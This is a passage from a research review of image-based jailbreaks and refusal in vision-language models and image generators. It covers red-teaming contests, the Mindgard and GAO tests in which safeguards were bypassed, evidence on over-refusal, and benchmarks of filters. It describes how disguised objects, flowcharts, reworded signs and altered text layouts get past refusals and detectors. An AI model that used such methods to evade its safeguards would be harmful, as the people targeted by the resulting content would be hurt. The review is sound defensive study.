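Safety training carried over less well to scenes, and the models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of the neutral questions about harmful scenes, but GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 10%. Some of the difference between scenes and words may arise simply because a photograph often conveys a request less precisely than a sentence does. The study also counted refusals rather than useful answers, so a model that misunderstood a scene counted as failing to refuse.

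*MMAligner* (2026) found a larger gap. Four open models refused unsafe requests 32 percentage points less often on average when part of the request was in a picture. The refusal rates of two closed models fell from 83% to 57% and from 69% to 47%. Two judge models both rated at least 97% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent in either form.

The choice of requests probably explains much of the disagreement. Both studies used MM-SafetyBench, a public collection of harmful requests with pictures, but Li and colleagues kept only requests that models consistently refused in text. In the other study, the open models refused between 30% and 82% of the typed requests. Refusal may carry over to pictures well for the most clearly harmful requests and poorly for less obvious ones.

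### The search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues also looked for "safety neurons", individual values inside a model that help cause it to refuse. They found values that differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then replaced each value with its average for harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. After disabling the neurons they found, they searched again for others that had begun to help cause refusals in their place.

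The search with typed requests found 48 to 130 neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total or less. Silencing them reduced refusals of openly harmful questions by an average of 43 percentage points. Refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question fell by 20 points, so the models use some of the same neurons to refuse both text and pictures.

The same search with pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model. Silencing these neurons had almost no effect on openly harmful questions, and no consistent effect on harmful pictures outside the set used in the search. The researchers conclude that visual safety is spread across many parts of the model rather than concentrated in a few neurons.

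Good evidence shows that the text neurons matter, but the effect ranged from 8 points in one model to 87 in another. In some models, silencing these neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and left the decision to refuse largely intact. The evidence about visual safety is weaker because it comes from a failed search in which 82.5% of the harmful pictures came from one collection.

Li and colleagues say that refusal depends primarily on the text query, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect because a blank image changed refusal rates by up to 34 points in their tests. Both findings can hold if the text decides the clear cases and the presence of an image changes the outcome in many borderline ones. In the safety-neuron study, replacing an openly harmful question with a harmless one changed the refusal rate by about 90 points, far more than any blank image did. The blank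 image had its largest effect on harmless requests that sound risky, raising Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 40.0% to 74.1%. The safety-neuron study included no such borderline requests.

### Recognising danger without refusing

A model might work out what a disguised picture means but still not refuse. Azulay and colleagues looked for signs of this in two open models, using scenes in which an everyday object replaced a dangerous one.

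One experiment on Qwen3-VL-32B measured how closely the vectors at the end of each request pointed along the refusal direction. Openly harmful text gave the strongest signal in the later layers, harmful pictures a moderate one, and disguised pictures a much weaker one.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, they examined which words the model was considering as it processed 20 such pictures. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to vectors from earlier layers:

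p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector at a given layer, W and b are the numbers the model uses in its final step, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. Words for the dangerous object remained likely in the later middle layers, even though the picture no longer showed it. Words for the harmless replacement became likely again only at the end. The researchers suggest that the model recovers the dangerous meaning from the surrounding scene, but that the refusal mechanism does not respond to it.

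The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. The weak refusal signal came from one model and the dangerous words from another, so the study did not show both in the same model. In the test with words, they asked the model to name an object, not to help with anything harmful. They also did not strengthen the refusal signal to see whether refusals returned, so its weakness may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

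The text version of the disguise also produced a weak refusal signal. On the same 32B model, attacks using disguised objects succeeded at nearly the same rate in text and in pictures. The mechanism may therefore explain why disguises work in general, but not why pictures would be especially vulnerable.

### Safety training with text, pictures or both

The most direct way to test whether safety training carries over to pictures is to change the training and measure the effect. An early study, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty et al., 2024), used unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain kinds of answer. Unlearning with text alone reduced attack success rates to below 8%, both for text attacks and for attacks that combined text and pictures. Adding pictures to the training did not help further and needed up to six times as much computing. However, *SEA* (2025) notes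 that unlearning with text does not work against attacks that come only from the image.

Safety training with pictures can also carry over to text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tested this on two older models, changing only the language-model part. Training against picture-based jailbreaks reduced the success rate of typed requests from 95% to 3% on InstructBLIP-7B. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same training stopped nearly all picture-based jailbreaks, but typed requests still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 74%.

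Wang and colleagues investigated what a model needs to learn from safety examples with pictures. They trained several LLaVA models on VLGuard, a public set of such examples, and on altered versions of it. They also trained on 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, with the answers replaced by refusals. Every version in the table except "VLGuard alone" also included 5,000 ordinary examples.

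| Training added to LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep success rate | Harmless text questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 92% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 77% |
| VLGuard with unrelated pictures | 0% | 79% |
| VLGuard alone | 0% | 52% |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | 0.2% | 90% |

The model learned nothing from the medical examples about which requests are dangerous, yet it refused nearly all the attacks. If it had only learned to refuse at random, it would have refused about 29% of them, the share of refusals in its training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognise dangerous requests in pictures. Its earlier training on pictures contained almost no refusals, so it had learned to answer any request that came with an image.

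This is strong evidence that the older models had kept at least some of their safety training, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. FigStep's pictures resemble one another, so the model may have learned to refuse pictures that looked unfamiliar. Consistent with this, its rate of answering one set of ordinary image questions fell from 100% to 88%. The researchers also used keyword matching, which probably exaggerated the original success rate. The result with unrelated pictures did not hold for every model, as FigStep still succeeded 38% of the time on one based on Llama 3.

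Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* that training without any refusals can also reduce attack success rates. They trained models on neutral questions about 700 menacing pictures, and suggest that the models learned to be vigilant from the pictures. But the training left the image encoder unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, so the models may have learned some of their caution from those answers instead.

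### The cost in needless refusals

Safety training with pictures can make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to imitate the answers in VLGuard. Its average safety score against jailbreaks rose from 89 to 97 out of 100, but its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 21% to 95%. Its average score on general ability tests fell from 78 to 17, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format.

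Their own method used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly judging whether the picture, the text and the combination were safe, and then for refusing or helping accordingly. The safety score rose to 99, and the rate of needless refusals barely changed, at 20%. The study had no version trained only on text, so it shows that the training method matters but not how much the pictures contributed.

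A model also has to learn when the picture changes the right answer. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a model that responded safely to a question about moving items across a border when the picture showed drugs, but also failed to help when the picture showed a suitcase. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) addresses this by pairing the same question with different pictures during training, and reports a better balance between safety and needless refusals on three kinds of model.

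### When the answer takes another form

How well safety training works may also depend on the form of the answer. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with models that can answer a question about a picture by marking a place in it with a point or a box. They wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same picture and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. Most pairs concerned social stereotypes, and 659 concerned direct harm.

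All five models refused less often when the researchers asked for a location than when they asked for words. On direct-harm requests, the average refusal rate was 63% for words and 19% for locations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, with 94% for words and 74% for locations. Instructions to refuse dangerous requests did not close the gap in any of the four models that could receive them.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with different kinds of refusal. The first two columns of results cover direct-harm requests, and the last covers a separate set of harmless requests.

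| Refusals in the added training | Refused when asked for words | Refused when asked for a location | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 10% | 15% |
| Requests for words only | 87% | 2% | 27% |
| Requests for locations only | 96% | 94% | 55% |
| Both | 93% | 97% | 25% |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies for mismatched generalization, because only the safety examples differed. Refusals taught with requests for words did not carry over to requests for locations at all. Training on requests for locations did carry over to words, but it also led to many more needless refusals. Training on both kinds of request largely avoided that increase.

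Another model in the study, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning favoured refusing 64.5% of the time, but it still marked a location in more than 99% of its answers. Marking a location only means giving coordinates, however, and nobody in these studies ran the same training experiment on a model that draws pictures.

### Meaning and refusal in image generators

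*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, November 2026) is the closest study of picture output. The researchers asked generators for pictures of signs with harmful messages. In a reworded version, the sentence on the sign no longer endorsed the message, but a separate part of the picture did.

Researchers tested GPT Image 2 on 300 requests whose direct versions it had failed to draw in an earlier run. On a new attempt, it produced a picture for 16.3% of the direct versions and 43.3% of the reworded ones. Nearly all the pictures in both groups endorsed the original message. Retrying alone got some direct requests through, so the 43.3% should be compared with 16.3%, not zero.

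The gap was smaller on random samples. GPT Image 2's rate rose from 78% to 91% on a mixed set of harmful requests, and from 6% to 11% on hateful statements. Seedream 5.0 Pro drew almost everything in either form.

Outsiders cannot examine GPT Image 2's internal vectors, so the researchers studied a text version of the same change in an open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. It refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% when the endorsement was removed, and 19.4% when it was restored. Removing the endorsement also weakened the refusal signal in 99 of 105 examples, and restoring the endorsement recovered only 63% of the loss.

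This study included tests of cause and effect, which the evidence from Azulay and colleagues did not. In 13 cases, the model had refused a request when it was stated directly but not when it was reworded. Replacing the model's internal state for the reworded request with its state for the direct one restored the refusal in 12 of those cases. This is partly unsurprising, because the replacement state came from a request that the model had refused. A better test took the average difference between the two states in those 13 cases and applied it to 15 new ones. This restored 11 refusals, compared with at most two for random changes, and caused two extra refusals among 26 harmless requests.

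The results support the idea that a model can recover a harmful meaning without fully recovering its tendency to refuse. But Xu and colleagues did not show that this happens inside image generators. Their requests also concerned messages such as stereotypes, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism applies to technical diagrams.

### Gaps in training, separate filters and policies about pictures

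Gaps in safety training are the explanation with the best experimental support. The open models in the blank-image and safety-neuron studies had no separate filter, yet their refusals changed with the picture. The location experiment changed refusals by changing only the training. The 43.8-point gap between text and image requests on one Gemini model also fits this explanation, although some of those images may only have copied the question.

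Separate filters could widen or narrow the gap in commercial products. A filter might block a typed request but miss the same words in a picture, or it might block an image after the generator has drawn it. Outside testers usually can't tell these cases apart. When no picture came back, Xu and colleagues could not determine whether a filter had blocked the request, a filter had blocked the result, or the generator had failed.

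A third possibility is that the safeguards work as intended but follow policies written mainly for what a picture shows, not for what it helps someone do. The low refusal rates in FVH-Bench are consistent with this, but they could also result from a training gap or from the placeholders, which made those requests look less dangerous.

A search found no experiment that tested the effect of the policy by itself. Researchers could test it by giving the same filter two written policies, one about what pictures show and one about what they enable people to do, and comparing which diagrams it blocks under each.

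## Red-teaming contests and tests of products in use

Most of the rates so far come from researchers who ran a prepared attack on a fixed list of requests. A real attacker would use a finished product, with all its filters, and could keep changing approach until something worked. Red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make models break their rules, better reflect that persistence. Tests of public chatbots also cover the rest of the product, including account bans.

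The table compares four such cases. GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress.

| Case | Role of pictures | What the testers obtained | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's visual challenge, March–April 2025 | Input | Harmful written answers | AI judges and people |
| ATLAS Challenge, March–May 2025 | Input | Harmful written answers | A judge model |
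| Mindgard's test of ChatGPT, reported June 2026 | Output | Violent and sexual pictures | BBC journalists saw some of them |
| GAO's tests of four chatbots, spring 2026 | Output, in at least two of the four plans | Attack plans, some with pictures | GAO investigators and outside experts |

### Gray Swan's visual challenge

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, offered $60,000 in prizes to people who could use pictures to get harmful answers from six vision-language models. Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, the company's own account, reports 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks in just over four weeks. Contestants made 41,233 submissions and used 193,309 turns, where a turn is a message to a model and its reply.

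Croft divides successes by turns and gets a success rate of about 7.5%. Dividing by submissions gives 35%. The first figure is low partly because one jailbreak can take several turns. A contestant who always succeeded on the fifth message would have a rate of 20%, even though every conversation succeeded. Contestants presumably submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, so the second figure may reflect how often the judges agreed with them more than how often the models complied.

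The success rate per turn ranged from 5.2% for the most resistant model to 9.4% for the least resistant. The range was wider in the benchmark results, where a single old picture attack succeeded 3.8% of the time on one model and 49.1% on another. But contestants chose where to focus their effort, so if the most skilled ones concentrated on the most resistant model, the contest results would understate how much the models differ. Croft does not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare these rates with other tests of them.

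Contestants had to get instructions for turning a parcel into a mail bomb, tactics for smuggling drugs through an airport, dangerously wrong advice about injecting insulin, a guess at a stranger's job from a portrait, and an exact address from a photograph of a skyline. Only the mail bomb task is clearly a dangerous technical request that a diagram might answer. Croft gives no success rates for individual tasks, so the total of 14,448 doesn't show how often contestants obtained weapon instructions.

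AI judges and people scored each submission for harmfulness, originality and whether it really relied on the image. The last criterion is useful because a jailbreak that works equally well with any picture attached is weak evidence about the effect of images. Some decisions were still difficult, such as whether a model that misjudged an optical illusion had failed at safety or just made a mistake about geometry. Croft does not say whether anyone checked that the dangerous instructions would work.

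One judge was surprised by how long contestants took to get an address. He thought the weaker models needed a lot of guidance to do the task at all, while the stronger ones recognised that they shouldn't reveal an address. The same two explanations, misunderstanding and refusal, complicate the laboratory results.

Croft concludes that a chatbot that refuses to discuss bombs in words will often discuss them when the request uses a picture. The contest can't establish that, because contestants did not have to try each request in words as well. The nearest thing to a comparison is Croft's remark that half the models refused a request involving a fake invoice when the picture was missing, but she doesn't say how many tries this was based on.

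The text of the prompts clearly contributed a lot to the attacks' success. The winner completed every task with one role-playing story, changing the picture and a line or two of text each time, and said all his techniques from text contests were still relevant. This fits the flowchart studies, where rewording the request accounted for much of the increase in success.

### The ATLAS Challenge 2025

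The ATLAS Challenge, whose winners criticised *FC-Attack* for putting the harmful content in its charts, was closer to a laboratory benchmark. According to the contest report by Ying and colleagues, 86 teams registered. In the first phase, each team had to create an image and text for each of 180 harmful requests, 30 from each of six risk areas. The organisers ran the entries on two small open models and used a judge model to assess whether each answer was harmful and on topic.

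The best 20 teams went on to a second phase with new requests and a third model, which the organisers did not name. Scores are average attack success rates across the models.

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams on the published list | 20 | 19 |
| Highest score | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Median score on the list | 77.5% | 64.0% |
| Lowest score on the list | 50.0% | 17.1% |

The top scores are less alarming than they look because teams had full access to the two open models and could test as many versions of an entry as they liked before submitting the best one. This is effectively best-of-K scoring with an unknown K. The published list also leaves out the other 66 teams, which were most of those competing. They had the same three weeks and the same access, but either scored no more than 50% in the first phase or had no valid result.

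Success in one phase was a poor predictor of success in the next. The leaders of the first phase fell from 97.0% to 66.2% and finished ninth. The eventual winners had earlier been tied for 14th with 66.7%. They attributed their improvement partly to relying more on typed text and less on text inside the picture, which the models understood less well. The organisers blamed the general fall in scores on harder tasks, but the new requests and the extra model were introduced at the same time, so it is unclear from the scores which mattered more.

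### Why contest totals do not give a rate for ordinary users

Suppose ten people compete to get secret recipes from the bakery's chatbot, and each sends 100 messages. Nine get nothing. The tenth finds a trick after 60 messages and uses it to get a recipe with each of her remaining 40.

The contest produced 40 successes from 1,000 messages, a rate of 4%. One contestant in ten succeeded. Anyone who learned the trick would succeed every time until the bakery fixed it. None of these figures is the chance that an ordinary customer would get a recipe, and the total would also be 40 if 40 unrelated tricks had each worked once.

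Croft describes participants in Gray Swan's contest reusing a handful of scripts with new images, so the 14,448 successes could come from far fewer distinct weaknesses. The number of weaknesses is probably more useful to a developer than the number of successes, because fixing one weakness might stop thousands of successful attacks.

Contestants also differ from other users. They had prizes to win, weeks to practise and feedback from the judges. Most people who use a chatbot never ask it for anything dangerous. The number of dangerous answers a product gives is roughly:

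number of dangerous requests × chance that each one succeeds

A contest can't be used to estimate how often people make dangerous requests, because every contestant makes them on purpose. It is also an unreliable guide to how often such requests get past safeguards. That rate could be lower for someone starting from scratch and higher for someone copying a method that a contestant has already perfected.

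The same caution applies to developers' own figures. The 1% to 2% rate of unsafe pictures in OpenAI's September 2026 tests does not apply to the 4 billion images its products make each week, because the test requests concentrated on prohibited content and ordinary requests do not.

### Mindgard's finding about ChatGPT images

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had got ChatGPT to produce graphic violent and sexual images. Its researchers had slightly changed a prompt, shared online, that people were using to make funny pictures. The prompt named no particular subject, according to CE Report's *Researchers raise concerns over ChatGPT image safeguards*, so the violence and sexual content came from ChatGPT.

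BBC journalists saw some of the pictures. MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's article, describes a man with a large head injury and a dead young woman covered in blood. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identifies the ChatGPT version as GPT-5.4.

Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently still not replied by 22 June, when Mindgard published its own account. OpenAI told the BBC that it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported the researchers' reply that small changes could still get round these safeguards. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard's prompt also worked on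 Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot.

The finding is a reason to doubt that filters would reliably catch a dangerous diagram. OpenAI's safety documents describe text classifiers that should block harmful image requests, but these have very little to detect in a prompt that mentions nothing harmful. That left the safeguards that check the finished picture, and at least some of the time they failed to block it. Blood and nudity should be among the easier things for such a safeguard to recognise, whereas a dangerous wiring diagram can look just like a harmless one.

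However, the prompt worked without asking for anything in particular. A forbidden picture produced this way can show that the filters failed without giving the user any technical instructions. Someone who wants a useful technical diagram has to convey what it should explain, which gives the safeguards something to detect. The generator also has to get the content right, whereas a gory picture needs no technical knowledge.

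Mindgard's finding shows that ChatGPT's image safeguards could fail, but it is weak evidence about how often ChatGPT would draw a dangerous diagram on request. The news reports give examples but no success rate.

### What OpenAI's own image tests leave out

Two months before the BBC's article, OpenAI reported that about 99% of outcomes were safe when it tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with its filters on. That result and Mindgard's finding can both be right, because a single phrase missing from the test requests can still defeat the system. OpenAI could add the phrase to its next test, but people will keep inventing new ones.

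For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested separately for rule-breaking pictures and for technical knowledge. Neither result shows how often the complete system would draw a diagram that is both dangerous and correct, which is the most important figure for technical requests.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. They randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques, which GAO has not published.

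The results of these tests included pictures, so the tests are not a clean baseline for conversation without them. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions a map and an image that helped to visualise the attacks. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) describes an image that accompanied one of the bombing plans. It also reports that a chatbot produced a four-step diagram and a simulated video for an attack on the grid.

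This is the most direct evidence from products in public use that a chatbot will illustrate a dangerous technical plan. It doesn't show that asking for a picture got past a refusal, because the investigators may have already bypassed the safeguards in words before the chatbots drew anything.

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News, one expert commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad. These checks are stronger than a judge model's. But they are described as checks on the plans as a whole, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the diagram was accurate or added anything to the text.

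GAO ran each chatbot only once, and all four runs succeeded. With so few runs, the true success rate could be well below 100%. If it were 47%, four successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

A run could also include many messages, so the result is not comparable with Gray Swan's 7.5% per turn. The two are compatible, because if every message had an independent 7.5% chance of success, someone who sent 50 would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

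The calculation assumes that messages are independent, which real ones aren't. Still, it shows that a low success rate per message may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying for an afternoon, unless another safeguard interrupts them.

Account bans could be a safeguard, but most laboratory tests leave them out. In GAO's tests, one chatbot's operator locked the investigators' account, but only after the chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake.

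The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. This is a fair criticism of any claim about uplift, but it doesn't alter the finding that the safeguards failed. GAO accepts that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Its tests did not measure how long this would take without AI.

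SpaceXAI also pointed out that the investigators used a paid US account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. The results may therefore not apply to all accounts, though someone planning an attack could also pay for one. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the tests. Updates do not always make a model safer, so the only way to check whether these did is to repeat the same tests on the new versions.

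The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN had researchers converse with ten chatbots while posing as users interested in committing violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The scenarios included school shootings and knife attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots gave actionable help to simulated teenagers, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

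That figure counts chatbots, not answers, so it doesn't show how often each one helped. It does show that a chatbot that draws a dangerous picture might have given the same help in words.

### Reported misuse

None of the reported cases of real misuse covered here is known to have involved a generated technical diagram. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. The article does not connect any of these cases with a picture.

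OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies of scams, the online targeting of people and covert influence operations. People running scams or propaganda campaigns have obvious uses for generated images, but not for technical diagrams.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has misused a diagram this way. Companies and police choose which cases to publish, and may not report whether a chatbot answered in words or with a drawing.

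## Tests of filters that screen pictures

Developers back up safety training with filters, which can screen a conversation at four points. Each point suits different failures, as the bakery shows:

| What the filter screens | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written request | A typed request for the secret recipe, or for a poster of it | A request that is disguised or partly in a picture |
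| Uploaded image | A photographed note asking for the recipe | A cake photograph that is a problem only beside the typed question |
| Text answer | The recipe, however the customer asked for it | A recipe that the chatbot draws instead of writing |
| Generated image | A recipe card, even if the request looked innocent | A card that the filter misreads or does not recognise as a recipe |

Screening the answer has an advantage over screening the request, whether pictures are the input or the output, because an attacker can disguise the request in almost any way but still needs an answer clear enough to use.

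### Detectors tested on pictures that enable harm

Zhu and colleagues tested filters on 500 generated pictures from FVH-Bench, their benchmark of pictures that help people do harm. They chose them at random from pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. To measure false alarms, they used GPT Image 2 to generate 200 harmless images, such as guides, notices, documents and app screens.

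Five of the filters were dedicated safety detectors, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma 2. The researchers also gave two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.4, a written policy on ten areas of risk and asked for a single verdict on each picture. Finally, they had the same two models check separate conditions for each way a picture can enable harm.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
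| --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and written request | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| General policy, Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.8% | 0% |
| General policy, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 0% |
| Separate conditions, Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4% | 0% |
| Separate conditions, GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0% |

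The dedicated detectors missed more than half of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so it was close to useless on this test. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful pictures when given the written request along with the picture, which is a good reason to screen the two together.

Some of these detectors may have done badly because their developers built them for other kinds of content, such as nudity and gore. That can't be the whole explanation, since ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral received the same written policy as the general-purpose models. ImageGuard's result is less certain than the others because the researchers had to repair its published configuration to run it, and its developers have not confirmed the repair.

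The harmless pictures were an easy test. They showed everyday, educational and administrative material, and the researchers checked that none contained anything harmful. The hard cases for a real filter are harmless pictures that resemble dangerous ones, such as a laboratory safety poster or a diagram from a chemistry textbook. A filter that never flags everyday pictures might still flag these by mistake.

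### Why it helps to ask what a picture enables

The best-performing method considers the five harmful functions in turn, such as guiding a dangerous action or fabricating evidence. For each one it asks whether the picture has the relevant content, whether that content is really harmful, and whether the presentation supports the harm. There is also an exception for context that removes the danger. The method flags a picture if, for at least one function:

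content AND harm AND support AND NOT exception

Suppose the bakery's filter is looking for pictures that would help someone make the secret cake. A photograph of the finished cake fails the content condition because it shows no procedure. A recipe card for an ordinary sponge shows a procedure, but the procedure isn't secret. A blurred copy of the secret recipe fails the support condition because nobody could follow it. The filter blocks a clear copy of the secret recipe because it meets all three conditions.

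A tidy layout and an educational tone can make a model that gives one overall verdict more likely to judge a picture safe. They have less influence if the model must assess whether someone could follow the steps and what would happen if they did. The general policy also prohibited material that facilitates harm, so the improvement probably comes from asking about each part separately rather than from mentioning what a picture enables. The small Qwen model's detection rate with the separate conditions was 18 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's with the general policy.

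Besides the questions, the new method gave the model close-up views of each picture. If the model classified a picture as safe, it checked it up to two more times for anything missed, and verified any possible problem it found before flagging the picture. Zhu and colleagues did not test the questions without these extra steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the questions.

The method also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers used its five functions to write the benchmark. It might catch fewer pictures that cause harm in some other way. The researchers report only overall recall, so it is unclear how well any of the filters would detect dangerous technical diagrams in particular.

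Each extra check of a picture costs money. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 1.57 model calls per picture, compared with one for the general policy. But a harmless picture needs at least three calls, one for the first check and two for the reviews, and nearly all pictures in real use are harmless. Based on the published recall and the method's rules, even the 700 test pictures should have needed at least 1.7 calls on average with GPT-5.4, so the reported average may cover only some of them.

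### Reading the words out of a generated picture

When the dangerous part of a picture is its text, a simpler approach is to extract the words and run them through an ordinary text filter. *Typo* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the study that disguised requests to four image generators, tested this on pictures from GPT Image 2. It used EasyOCR, a free program, to extract the text and Llama Guard to classify it.

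This combination of a reading program and a text filter missed only 9% of the pictures with an ordinary layout. The researchers then tried four kinds of altered layout that people could still read. The combination missed more than 60% of the pictures of each kind, and 81% of the kind it handled worst. The text filter checks only the words it receives, so it fails if the reading program garbles them.

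A better text reader than EasyOCR would probably help. A picture counted as a success only if GPT-5 rated its content as severe and actionable, so GPT-5 could apparently read many pictures that EasyOCR could not. GPT-5's task was easier, though, because it was given the request each picture was supposed to answer, and a filter on the finished picture may not have that information.

Xie and colleagues tested four other filters against the same attack, and all did worse than the filter that read the words in an ordinary layout. Two of the four screened the written request. One looked for forbidden keywords and missed 95% of the attacks, and the other looked for improbable strings of words and missed 96%. Such high miss rates are to be expected when the attacker has rewritten the request in innocent, fluent language.

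The other two filters judged the picture as a whole. The first, based on an image-recognition model called CLIP, missed 95% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The second, Q16, missed 78% and wrongly flagged 7%. Both rely on research from 2021 and 2022, before generators could draw a page of readable instructions, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best filters of 2026 work.

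### Defences against picture input

Azulay and colleagues screened the text answers to their coded-message attack with Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a small text filter with 0.6 billion parameters. The filter flagged most of the answers the judges counted as full successes and few of the refusals.

This is encouraging because the filter didn't need to understand the code. The model had already decoded the message and answered in ordinary language. The researchers recommend that developers use such filters alongside their other safeguards. They also suggest that some of the apparent misses were mistakes by the judges.

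But they tested only one of their four attacks this way, and refusals are about the easiest harmless answers to recognise. A filter that passes "I can't help with that" might still block a legitimate explanation of how a household chemical works. To find out how often, researchers would have to run it on helpful answers to harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against the flowcharts in *FC-Attack*. Llama Guard 3 Vision screens the picture and text before the model answers. JailGuard creates variations of the input and checks whether the responses differ. The two versions of AdaShield add defensive instructions to the user's request, so they are not filters. One uses fixed instructions, and the other has a language model adapt them.

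The table shows averages for the seven models. A request counts as a success if any of three flowcharts worked. The usefulness scores, out of 100, are calculated from the researchers' results on MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about pictures.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6% | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 51.7% | Not tested |
| JailGuard | 51.4% | Not tested |
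| AdaShield, fixed instructions | 6.9% | 49.2 |
| AdaShield, adapted instructions | 1.7% | 51.4 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two detection methods did badly because flowcharts are mostly text and the methods work better on visual content. The scoring rule also made both methods look weaker than they were on a single chart. Each request had three charts, and a filter counted as stopping the request only if it blocked every chart that would otherwise have worked.

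AdaShield nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also made the models less useful, and that trade-off was easier to justify for some models than for others. With the adapted instructions, the attack's success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 94% to 4%, while the model's usefulness score fell only from 64.2 to 59.9. GPT-4o mini lost about twice as much usefulness, dropping from 58.0 to 49.0, although the attack had worked on only 5 of 50 requests without the defense. InternVL-2.5 became much safer, but its usefulness score dropped from 53.1 to 36.7. These losses would affect every user, including the great majority who never upload a dangerous flowchart.

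The researchers also didn't adapt the attack after adding the defences. Someone who knew about AdaShield could change the charts or the accompanying text to get around it, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 1.7% of the time.

### False alarms when harmful pictures are rare

Most of the filters in the FVH-Bench test raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures. That doesn't mean they never would. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless pictures, the chance that it flags none of 200 is:

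(1 − f)^200

If the actual false positive rate f is about 1.5%, the chance of a perfect result is 5%, so a perfect result is still reasonably compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%.

If people generated a million pictures and 100 were harmful, a filter with 90.8% recall would catch about 91 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the other 999,900, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms, and only about one in 166 flagged pictures would be harmful. The share of harmful pictures in this example is invented, because nobody has published the real one.

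The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If b is the share of all pictures that are harmful, then:

precision = recall × b / [recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)]

Because b is so small here, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million pictures | Harmful pictures caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 91 | 0.6% |
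| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91 | 48% |

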